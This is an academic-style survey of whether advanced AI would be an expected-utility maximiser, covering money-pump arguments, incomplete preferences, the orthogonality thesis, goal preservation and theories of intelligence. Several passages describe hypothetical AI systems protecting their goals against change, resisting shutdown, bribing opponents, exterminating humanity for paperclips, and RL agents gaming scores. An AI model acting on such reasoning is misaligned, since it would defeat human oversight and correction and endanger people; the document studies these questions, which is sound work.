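The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended all four axioms with money-pump arguments in a 2022 book. In his argument for completeness, he assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. An agent following Thornley's rule also takes past options into account. Thornley replies that even if this were irrational, an advanced AI might still do it. Gustafsson assumes completeness in his arguments for the other three axioms, so those arguments don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

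### What Thornley's critics say

One critic argued that an agent following the rule will act more and more as if its preferences were complete. Once it has chosen the egg over the album, it must refuse a damaged album, just as if it had ranked the egg higher. Thornley accepts that a wide enough variety of past choices would make the agent act as if its preferences were complete. But the agent might take a very long time to face such a variety of choices, or might never face it. Another reader pointed out that the rule has a drawback, because the agent has to remember what it has turned down.

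A more serious criticism is that an agent with incomplete preferences will miss opportunities. John Wentworth once argued that nothing was wrong with an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never wants to trade. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell retract this. They argue that such an agent can do better, even by its original preferences, if it commits to a more complete set.

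Suppose an agent wants both apples and bananas but can't compare their value. A coin toss will decide which of two offers it gets:

| | Apples | Bananas |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +3 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | +3 |
| Average if it accepts either offer | +1 | +1 |

If it waits for the toss and refuses any trade that would lose it apples or bananas, it gains nothing. If it commits before the toss to accepting whichever offer comes, it gains one apple and one banana on average. It then behaves like an agent that values apples and bananas on a single scale.

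This gives an agent a reason to fill some of the gaps in its preferences, but not necessarily all of them. The agent in the example would make the same commitment whether it valued an apple at half a banana or at two bananas. It could still have no preference between one apple and one banana.

Another reader proposed a weaker theorem, which Thornley thought sounded right. Under this theorem, an agent with gaps in its preferences would behave as if it picked one of several utility functions at random, then maximised it throughout a series of choices. If so, the agent could look like an ordinary maximiser in any one series and still pursue different things in the next.

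Gaps in its preferences could also make an AI system safer. An agent with no preference about when people switched it off would have no reason to spend resources on hastening or delaying the shutdown. Thornley has since proposed that developers try to build such agents.

### The objection that maximising takes too much computing

The idea of bounded rationality comes from Herbert Simon, who helped to develop the General Problem Solver. He argued in the 1950s that people decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing.

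Satisficing can be the same as maximising if we count the cost of looking. Suppose flats in a city are worth anything from 0 to 100 to a buyer, with every value equally likely. Each viewing costs her 2, and she can't go back to a flat she has turned down.

| Takes the first flat worth at least | Average value of flat | Average number of viewings | Average value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 2.5 | 75 |
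| 80 | 90 | 5 | 80 |
| 90 | 95 | 10 | 75 |

The best standard is 80, so a buyer who takes the first flat worth at least that much is both satisficing and maximising expected utility. But to work out that 80 is best, she has to know the range of flats and the cost of viewing them. Finding this out takes time, and so does deciding how much time to spend on it. At some point she has to stop calculating and rely on a rule of thumb.

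Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a "serious drawback" of the classical theory, since the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that maximising is physically impossible for any realistic goal because there are too many possibilities to compare. Suppose a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That gives 30^60 possible sequences of moves, or about 4 × 10^88, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A chatbot writing a 500-word answer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible answers. The problem is even harder in the real world, where there is no limit to what might happen next.

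Heylighen applies this to a machine that wants to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. It would have to consider hurricanes, termites, computer viruses, nesting birds and much else, and find the best defence against each. The defences would affect one another. For example, replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but increase the risk of rust. He concludes that such a machine is astronomically unlikely to achieve the instrumental goals that would make it ready to exterminate humanity.

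This conclusion doesn't follow. Chess programs don't examine 10^88 sequences either, but they easily beat the best human players. A paperclip machine would only need to plan better than anyone who tried to stop it, not prepare for every possible obstacle. And some problems can be solved without checking every possibility. For example, a navigation program can find the shortest route across a country without looking at each route separately.

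Heylighen answers that shortcuts depend on values. An agent can ignore most possibilities only if it already has some sense of what is relevant, and living things get this from the many separate values that evolution gave them. He thinks language models get it from human writing. But shortcuts can also serve a single goal. A chess program scores positions by features such as the number of pieces each side has, and these scores matter only because they help it win.

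The computing objection weakens step 2. An agent that relies on shortcuts will probably make inconsistent choices somewhere, and finding every inconsistency would take more computing power than it has. More intelligence might make consistency harder, because an agent that notices more differences between situations has more preferences to keep consistent.

Levine also describes active inference, a neuroscience theory designed to account for limited computing power. An active inference agent considers only a simple family of beliefs and picks the one closest to what the evidence supports. Its goal is a probability distribution over what it would like to observe. For example, a creature that "expects" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

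The agent chooses a policy by how well it expects the results to match its goal and how much it expects to learn. It values information for its own sake, whereas an ideal maximiser would have to work out how each piece of information would be useful. Levine shows that without this value for information, the agent would maximise expected utility, with a utility function that depends only on its observations. The theory therefore has much in common with exact maximising, although it was built to avoid the demands of doing it.

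### Bales on whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales assessed the whole argument in 2023. Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of Bales's paper, explains that we could predict how future AI systems will behave if three claims were true:

- AI will avoid exploitation.
- Avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility.
- We can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility.

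Bales rejects all three as they stand. He rejects the claim about prediction for Shah's reason, that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

Bales rejects the claim that avoiding exploitation means maximising because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent will not accept any risk of some terrible outcome. It will pay a penny to avoid a risk of 10%, 1%, 0.1% or one in a trillion. The agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, though the trade may look foolish. Bales is less worried than Thornley about completeness. He uses "preference" to mean only how a system is disposed to choose, and suspects that the argument for completeness works for preferences in this sense.

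His case against the claim that AI will avoid exploitation starts with organisations that survive fierce competition despite inconsistent preferences. Imagine a company board that decides by majority vote:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a three-person board, Alice and Bob outvote Carol to prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to prefer Y to Z, and Alice and Carol outvote Bob to prefer Z to X. The board therefore has circular preferences, although none of its members do. Many companies still make decisions by majority vote, presumably because the danger of being exploited is small or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

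Bales then considers whether removing such weaknesses from an AI system is worthwhile. A money pump is dangerous only if someone knows the system's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Anyone that determined could cheat the system in other ways, such as by giving it false information. Teaching the system about finance might be a better use of effort than making its preferences consistent.

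An AI system might also have a reason to keep its inconsistent preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. If it makes the successor prefer A to C instead, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which is a change for the worse by the first system's standards.

Bales thinks that these costs probably outweigh the benefits of removing every weakness. But he allows that the pressure to avoid exploitation could make advanced AI systems more like expected utility maximisers. Researchers can look for this tendency by measuring the preferences of language models. Bales expects the pressure to be strongest in situations that a system often meets and where others are likely to exploit it. A system that traded with people every day might therefore lose the weaknesses that people could exploit but keep others that nobody had found.

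## Whether intelligence includes judging one's own goals

Money pumps test whether an agent's preferences are consistent, not whether they are worth having, so an agent that cared only about paperclips could pass every such test. Some philosophers doubt that such an agent could be a superintelligence, because a mind that reasoned better than humans about everything would presumably reason better about what to want.

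Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, distinguished two kinds of rational action. In instrumentally rational action, a person predicts how things and other people will behave, and uses this to reach ends they have weighed up. In value-rational action, a person does something because they believe it is right or worthy in itself, whatever the consequences. A captain who stays on a sinking ship out of duty acts this way. Weber noticed that the more absolute a value is to someone, the less they consider the consequences, so the captain's behaviour looks irrational from an instrumental point of view.

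Ends-rationality, the ability to choose or revise one's ends for good reasons, differs from value rationality. The captain may never have asked whether his duty makes sense. Amartya Sen imagined someone who sees a man cutting off his toes with a blunt knife and advises him to use a sharper one. The advice is instrumentally sound, but Sen thought that being rational also means examining one's objectives, which is closer to ends-rationality.

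People who disagree about whether intelligence includes ends-rationality may be disagreeing about any of these questions:

- what the word "intelligence" should mean
- whether anyone has reasons to prefer one goal to another, apart from what they already want
- whether a superintelligence would in fact give up a bad goal

Someone could believe that there are excellent reasons not to fill the world with paperclips and still expect a machine to ignore them.

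### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, start from the meaning of the word. They examine the usual argument that superintelligence could wipe out humanity:

1. The argument has two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
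2. The premise about control needs general intelligence, which is the kind humans have, but more of it.
3. The orthogonality thesis needs instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal without questioning the goal.
4. If "intelligence" means something different in each premise, the conclusion doesn't follow and the argument is invalid.
5. If it means general intelligence in both, the orthogonality thesis is false, because a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and change them.
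6. If it means instrumental intelligence in both, the premise about control is false, because a system that can't look beyond its task won't escape anyone's control.
7. So the argument is either invalid or has a false premise.

Fodor had already accused Bostrom of switching between senses of the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon also explain why escaping control would take general intelligence. A chess program plays better than any human but has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. People do this all the time. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide to let the child win, or stop playing because something more important has come up.

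Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. People who worry about superintelligence expect such a system to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They don't expect it to realise that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that the system could have the first two thoughts but not the last two.

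The premise about control is stronger than the argument needs, because a serious chance of losing control would be enough to create a risk. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that an AI system might overpower humanity by being better than us in a few strategically important areas, without being a superintelligence. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly, though they don't think it should be called a general superintelligence.

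### Häggström's four possibilities

Müller and Cannon mention four ways in which a general intelligence might fail to improve its goals. The mathematician Olle Häggström takes them one at a time. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives these answers:

- **It can't reflect on its goals.** This contradicts the definition of superintelligence, since ethical reasoning is one of the things humans do.
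- **It can reflect on its goals but doesn't.** It would certainly think about its instrumental goals, because choosing good ones is part of planning. Nobody knows how often it would think about its final goals, and the answer may depend on its design.
- **It reflects on its goals but doesn't revise them.** Häggström thinks this is what would usually happen.
- **It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones.** This makes no sense to him, because an AI system's goals are whatever it acts to achieve.

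Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should care about forests instead, and predicts these results:

| Choice | Paperclips made | Hectares of forest saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Switch to the forest goal | 1,000 | 50,000 |

The AI needs a standard to decide which goal is better. It should switch if it counts hectares, but while it is deciding, it still cares only about paperclips, so it counts those and keeps its goal. In a plain-language summary of his paper, Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, which would be bad for his current goal.

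The paperclip maximiser would give up its goal in special circumstances. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the maximiser's source code and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the maximiser obeys, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser obeys, because that leads to more paperclips.

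The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, it had never been a true paperclip maximiser, and its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which is part of the dispute.

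Müller and Cannon can point to humans, who do sometimes examine their goals, change them and act on the new ones. Häggström suggests that we do this because we are confused about what we want, if we have final goals at all. Whether or not he is right about humans, his argument works well for an agent that already ranks everything by one standard, but less well for one with many conflicting desires and no settled way to choose between them, since such an agent could use some of its desires to criticise others. The argument therefore can't show that a superintelligence would keep its goals unless there is some other reason to expect it to be a maximiser.

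Häggström also argues that the Go player could think about ethics. It could consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, but it would conclude that it doesn't, because to this player "utility" means winning at Go. If someone explained that killing everyone would reduce happiness in the world, it would agree but still go ahead. More intelligence helps an agent reject false claims as well as accept true ones, so the dispute depends on whether any moral claims are true for every agent, and whether knowing them would change what the agent did.

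### Whether moral knowledge would change what a system wants

Häggström thinks reflection would reliably lead a superintelligence to morality only if three things were true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out, so he thinks the possibility should lower our estimate of the risk from AI, but not to zero.

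Many experts accept parts of it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65% of those specialising in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung expects realists to be less likely than others to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

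Dung argues that even this combination would not make a superintelligence moral. Suppose a professor of moral philosophy writes excellent papers on ethics and gives wise advice, but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a professor could exist, but say that the professor isn't making real moral judgements, only using the words as other people use them. Dung calls it "not comforting" that internalists would have to say the same of a machine that explained perfectly why killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

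An internalist could answer that a machine without real moral judgement lacks an important kind of understanding, and so isn't superintelligent. But this answer would change only what we call the machine, which could still have every ability it needed to defeat us.

Another argument is that moral abilities develop together with other abilities. Dung's summary includes an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence that intelligence improves people's goals, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and would have had to leave however well they reasoned about ethics.

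The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more careful case, drawing partly on research into the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant facts may depend on each other, so it would be hard to remove one from a highly intelligent system without damaging the other. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not skill in moral reasoning, so a system could reason well about morality without caring about it. This reply works only if "responding" to ethical facts means recognising them. If it also means being motivated by them, Railton is making a prediction that only evidence about how minds develop could refute.

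Even a superintelligence that discovered objective morality and obeyed it might not be good for us. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that morality requires the greatest possible amount of pleasure. A moral machine would then have reason to rebuild all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the machine gets the other galaxies.

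### Korsgaard on why anyone should take the means

Most philosophers accept that people ought to take the means to their ends. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2008), who defends a version of Kant's ethics, asks in *The normativity of instrumental reason* where this "ought" comes from. She disagrees with Hume's followers, who think that instrumental rationality needs no support from any other kind of reason.

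Suppose a man says that he wants to learn Welsh. He knows that he will have to practise, but every evening he watches television instead. We can call him irrational only if we assume that he has some reason to learn Welsh even when he doesn't feel like it. If his ends are just whatever he wants most at the time, his end each evening is to watch television, and he is pursuing it effectively. Korsgaard concludes that the instrumental principle can't stand alone, because nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless there are also principles that tell us to adopt certain ends.

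If Korsgaard is right, nobody can accept instrumental rationality as a requirement and dismiss reasoning about ends as a matter of taste. *Against All Reason?* replies on Hume's side that a requirement of reason must be one we can reasonably expect people to meet, but that they could fail to meet. The paper surveys several versions of the instrumental principle and finds none that passes both tests, so there may be no such requirement for Korsgaard to build on. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* objects, from within Kant scholarship, that her reading confuses the rules of instrumental reasoning with those of morality.

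This debate is about what reason requires, but a machine can be dangerous even if reason requires nothing of it. A chess program finds strong moves because its programmers built it to, not because it recognises that it ought to. A Kantian might refuse to call the program rational, or deny that it has ends in the full sense. Both responses are consistent with Korsgaard's argument, but they don't change how well the program plays.

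### Petersen on goals that a system has to learn

Some Kantians think that anyone who acts on fully consistent principles will be ethical. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that a perfectly consistent Caligula could aim to cause as much suffering as possible. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) accepts that consistency alone may not be enough, but argues that it could make a machine ethical if the machine has to learn its goal.

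He points out that "make as many paperclips as possible" is a vague instruction. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out the answers itself.

But learning needs a standard of success. If the machine has a standard for judging its final goal, that standard seems to be its real final goal, and if it has none, any change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that the machine can make its goal more specific by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. Wiggins similarly reads Aristotle as saying that deliberating about a happy life includes working out what such a life would be. Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value good company over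 money, seems to have learned something about what to want, not just changed his tastes.

Petersen then argues from consistency to concern for others:

1. A consistent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, or its plans will fail.
2. Software can copy itself, split and merge, so there is no sharp line between its future selves and other agents that carry on its goals.
3. The same is true of the past. The machine is carrying on the goals of the people who designed it, who wanted paperclips for holding paper.
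4. Those people were in turn carrying on goals they shared with others, so the machine has to find a version of its goal that fits with everyone's.
5. Balancing everyone's goals in this way is ethical reasoning, or very close to it.

In support of the first step, Petersen returns to Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a woman called Hortense with the same attitude, who books painful operations for Tuesdays to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom had said that someone like this could be an excellent planner, but Hortense has to plan around her own resistance. The example shows that some strange goals make planning harder, but it doesn't count against the paperclip maximiser, whose goal stays the same from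 day to day.

Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from the machine's future selves to its designers. A machine could understand exactly why people wanted paperclips without wanting them for the same reason. Humans have learned that evolution shaped their desires in ways that led to more offspring, yet many use contraception. Petersen could reply that a machine still working out its goal has only its designers' goals to guide it. But the machine might settle on a crude version of its goal long before it was wise enough to consult anyone else's.

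Petersen himself gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. He also accepts that his argument would not apply if someone could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, because the machine would then have nothing to learn about its goal.

### The timing problem

Häggström and Dung rely on the idea that a rational agent has reason to protect its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals.

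In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to drop this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. Declining would have been a mistake if she still had the goal, but she had already dropped it. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, when she did have it. So she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

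Southan and his co-authors accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They claim only that an agent that dropped its goal would not be making an instrumental mistake, and they don't predict that AI systems will do this. Such an agent might be making another kind of mistake, for example if it had good reasons to value what it gave up, but those would be reasons about ends.

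The strongest reply comes from a critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press it. The critic says she makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and is refusing to do something necessary to get one. It doesn't matter that she won't mind later, because a person is instrumentally irrational if she fails to take the necessary means to her goal, whether or not she ends up disappointed.

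Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. They agree that people shouldn't normally throw away something they will need to achieve their goals, but they make an exception for the goal itself, because someone who drops a goal no longer has it and so can't fail at it.

The critic's reply seems right about Marian, because what she wants on the first day is a blue wall, not success at whatever she happens to want on the second. But it depends on how an agent evaluates the future. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips today by either of two methods, one of which will also make it care only about cakes from tomorrow:

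- If it considers only today's paperclips, the methods are equally good.
- If it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, it will avoid the method that changes its goal.
- If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, it may be happy to change, and would gain most by switching to a goal that is very easy to achieve.

People who expect a superintelligence to protect its goals have the second kind of machine in mind. In the same discussion, Southan agreed that developers might plausibly build such systems, but said that this would be a fact about those systems and not a consequence of instrumental rationality. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds more support for the usual view. He uses decision theory to conclude that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards keeping them. This bias is weaker than a requirement, but it may be enough to predict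 that a superintelligence would protect its goals.

### Whether goals would survive a growing understanding

Dung thinks that the way people train AI systems gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, developers choose the reward separately from the learning method. They can train a sophisticated system to maximise something as trivial as a video game score, and some systems have learned to go round in circles for ever because that earned more points than playing properly. These systems did not start judging whether the score was worth maximising as they became more skilled. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs, and whether the argument extends to other kinds of training. Levine's warning about trained agents also applies here, since such a system may not adopt the reward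 as its goal.

Some critics argued in 2026 that the usual picture wrongly treats understanding and goals as separate parts of a mind. An agent has to express its goals in the concepts it has, and learning can change those concepts. If a man who lives to please the gods stops believing in them, he will have to find a new aim or reinterpret the old one. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor calls a view of this kind the obliqueness thesis, because on this view intelligence and goals are neither independent nor perfectly aligned.

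Followers of the philosopher Nick Land go further and say that goals would change in a particular direction. They argue that a machine with a crude goal has to keep translating it into ever more advanced ways of understanding the world. This takes effort, so in a long competition the machine would lose to those that valued intelligence and capability for their own sake. These critics expect the winners to pursue greater intelligence instead of turning the stars into paperclips, but they don't expect the winners to be kind to humans.

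Translation could take very little effort, however. A superintelligence with a fixed goal could spend nearly all its time becoming more capable, and only occasionally check what counted as a paperclip. These critics accept that it might also win the competition before the extra effort mattered.

A more hopeful argument concerns goals such as "improve human wellbeing". Nobody can define wellbeing completely, so a machine with this goal would have to study what makes people's lives go well. It might discover that people need freedom as well as comfort, and change its plans. This is a good reason to expect that understanding would help a machine pursue a good goal, but it doesn't explain how a machine with a bad goal would acquire a better one. To test whether greater intelligence also improves the goals themselves, researchers could train systems without examples of moral opinion and check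 whether the more capable ones still reached similar ethical conclusions. That would be hard with language models, because human writing is full of moral opinion.

Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström describes these predictions in terms of the goals at which an agent's reflection would stop. The orthogonality thesis implies that an agent could start with almost any goal and keep it, while the Moral Realism Tall Order implies that every sufficiently intelligent agent would end up with the same goal. There could also be a limited number of goals at which reflection stops. For example, two patriots from rival countries might give up many of their prejudices as they learned more, yet each remain loyal to the country where they happened to be born. In that case, developers couldn't choose any goal they liked and expect a superintelligence to keep it, but they could still influence which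 of the lasting goals it ended up with.

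## Whether intelligence is one ability or many

The orthogonality thesis treats intelligence as something a system can have more or less of, whatever its goals. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether human intelligence is such a quantity, and AI researchers now apply the psychologists' statistical methods to language models.

### What intelligence tests have in common

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton helped spread the idea that people are born with different amounts of intelligence. Rees writes in *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* that societies then used this supposed quality to sort people into hierarchies. In the 1880s Galton measured the eyesight, reaction times and grip of visitors to his London laboratory because he believed that able people had sharper senses. These measurements predicted achievement poorly. He had more lasting success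 with a way of measuring correlation. Two sets of scores have a correlation of 1 if they rise and fall exactly together, and 0 if neither helps predict the other.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests look unrelated. Charles Spearman used these correlations in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) to argue that every test draws partly on a general ability, which he called *g*, and partly on something specific to that test.

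If *g* is all that the tests share, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with *g*. A psychologist can therefore work out how much each test depends on *g* without measuring *g* directly. Suppose that three tests have these correlations:

- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.56
- vocabulary and jigsaw puzzles: 0.48
- arithmetic and jigsaw puzzles: 0.42

Multiplying the two correlations that involve vocabulary and dividing by the third gives (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64. The square root of this, 0.8, is vocabulary's correlation with *g*. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles.

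A fourth test can show that *g* doesn't fully explain the correlations between tests. If algebra has a correlation of 0.5 with *g*, its correlation with arithmetic should be 0.35. If the actual correlation is 0.6, the two tests must also share some mathematical ability.

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone thought that clusters like this mattered more than *g*. In 1938 he described several primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, memory and spatial ability. But scores for these abilities correlate too, so later researchers could extract *g* from them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the hierarchy that John Carroll drew in 1993 from a survey of such studies. The hierarchy has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow abilities at the bottom.

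Howard Gardner broke more sharply with Spearman in 1983, arguing that people have several separate intelligences, including musical, spatial, bodily and interpersonal ones. He relied less on test scores than on evidence such as brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare the rest. Complete separation is hard to reconcile with the test results, because psychologists have rarely found a cognitive ability independent of *g*. But a single factor typically accounts for only 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, according to Krakauer, so other abilities could explain much of the rest.

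The correlations are well established, but their cause is not. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests could correlate without any general ability. If the mind has 100 independent processes and each test uses 50 of them at random, two tests will have about 25 processes in common, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Abilities might also strengthen one another, as when a child who reads well learns more science. On either account, *g* would summarise people's test scores without causing them, just as a share index summarises share prices.

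### How far intelligence and good judgement come apart

Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill in finding means resembles what psychologists call instrumental rationality. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, point out that IQ tests don't measure this directly. In one of their examples, a virus infects one person in 1,000. A test for it detects every infection, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. When people are asked how likely it is that someone with a positive result has the virus, they most often answer 95%. The right answer is about 2%, because for every infected person who tests positive, about 50 healthy people do too.

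Stanovich and West report correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and success at many problems in probability and scientific reasoning. Squaring these figures shows that intelligence accounts for only about 4–12% of the variation in success. Intelligence is almost unrelated to myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's existing opinions. When each participant sees only one version of a question, intelligence is also largely unrelated to framing effects, in which a change of wording changes people's choices.

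Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, found a stronger connection. They gave 331 people several tests of rationality and several of intelligence, and used what the tests of each had in common to reduce measurement error. Rationality and general intelligence correlated at 0.54, though some of the rationality tests didn't fit the common factor. Their participants also varied widely in ability, whereas Stanovich and West drew mainly on university students, whose narrower range of ability makes correlations smaller.

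Some of the remaining gap may come from poor tests of bias, since an unreliable test can't correlate strongly with anything. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies of 41 biases and concluded that some biases still lacked reliable measures. Even so, a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in rationality unexplained.

These results count against equating the intelligence that IQ tests measure with instrumental rationality. They don't refute Legg and Hutter, who could say that people who misjudge risks are less intelligent in their sense, whatever their IQ. But if so, excellent results on puzzles and exams would be weak evidence of intelligence in that sense. The findings on framing are also relevant to the prediction that a superintelligence would maximise utility, because someone whose choices depend on wording has inconsistent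 preferences, and in people a high IQ does little to prevent this.

Machines might differ from people here. Stanovich and West blame many errors on a reluctance to think hard. In one of their examples, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard said 10p, although they could easily have checked their answer. A machine that always checked its first answer would avoid this kind of error without being any better at arithmetic than the students.

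### The desert ant

One side of the wider dispute, which Oldenburg and colleagues call intelligence realism, holds that a single computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that scientists can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe that intelligence consists of many processes, each of which we can understand only in the environment where it developed, and that no universal standard exists for comparing them. Many researchers fall in between. For example, a researcher might believe in a universal process but test abilities separately because nobody has a practical way to measure that process.

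Desert ants live where there are few landmarks. An ant searching for food keeps track of how far it has gone and in which directions, so it can go straight home. If it has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north, it needs to go 50 metres roughly south-west. This method would be hopeless in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that steered by landmarks would do much better. Pluralists conclude that no way of navigating is best everywhere.

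Realists answer that the two animals have different solutions to the same abstract problem of planning a good path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that this problem exists only in the mind of the person studying the animals. They think the ant just responds to its surroundings in ways that helped its ancestors survive, without planning a path.

The realists have the stronger argument about navigation. Both animals need to get home, and we can check whether they do without assuming that they have a plan. An animal that could switch between the two methods would get home from more places than either animal can. But it is much harder to name a problem that navigating, writing a song and comforting a friend all solve. All three could be called "achieving one's goals", but that doesn't mean a single process produces them.

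Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has its own problem. If any strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, avoid that difficulty. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and say it is more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they argue that no one can turn it into a single score without choosing arbitrarily how much each task counts. People would score badly, for example, if the environments included the deep sea or the tasks included detecting electric fields in water.

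Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman performance at some tasks with errors that few people would make. An image-recognition program might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, for example. They compare such a mistake to an optical illusion, which fools people without proving them unintelligent, whereas if intelligence were a single scale, the mistake would suggest that the program was far below us. Similarly, a high IQ score doesn't show that an AI system has the other abilities that usually accompany one in people.

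They also claim, citing Gardner, that intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence for *g*. Their argument about AI doesn't depend on this claim, because abilities that correlate in people might not correlate in a machine that works differently.

This possibility bears on a well-known criticism of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Leslie's (2019) review in *Nature*, *Raging robots, hapless humans*, praised the book's attention to ethics but called its account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". Leslie objected that Russell reduces intelligence to instrumental rationality, then gives examples of machines that behave absurdly. In one, a household robot cooks the family's cat to feed a hungry child, and in another, a system gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Leslie wrote that "one struggles to identify any intelligence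 here".

Leslie is right that the robot isn't a superintelligence if it doesn't realise that the family loves the cat, since understanding people is one of the things humans do well. But a strange intelligence could have this gap and still be excellent at planning and cooking. The system that causes tumours, by contrast, could know exactly how people would feel about them and cause them anyway, because its objective includes only the cure.

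### The no-free-lunch theorem

Two mathematical results, known as no-free-lunch theorems, seem to support the pluralists. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that no method of learning predicts new cases better than any other, if we average over every pattern the world could follow. He and William Macready proved a similar theorem about search methods in 1997.

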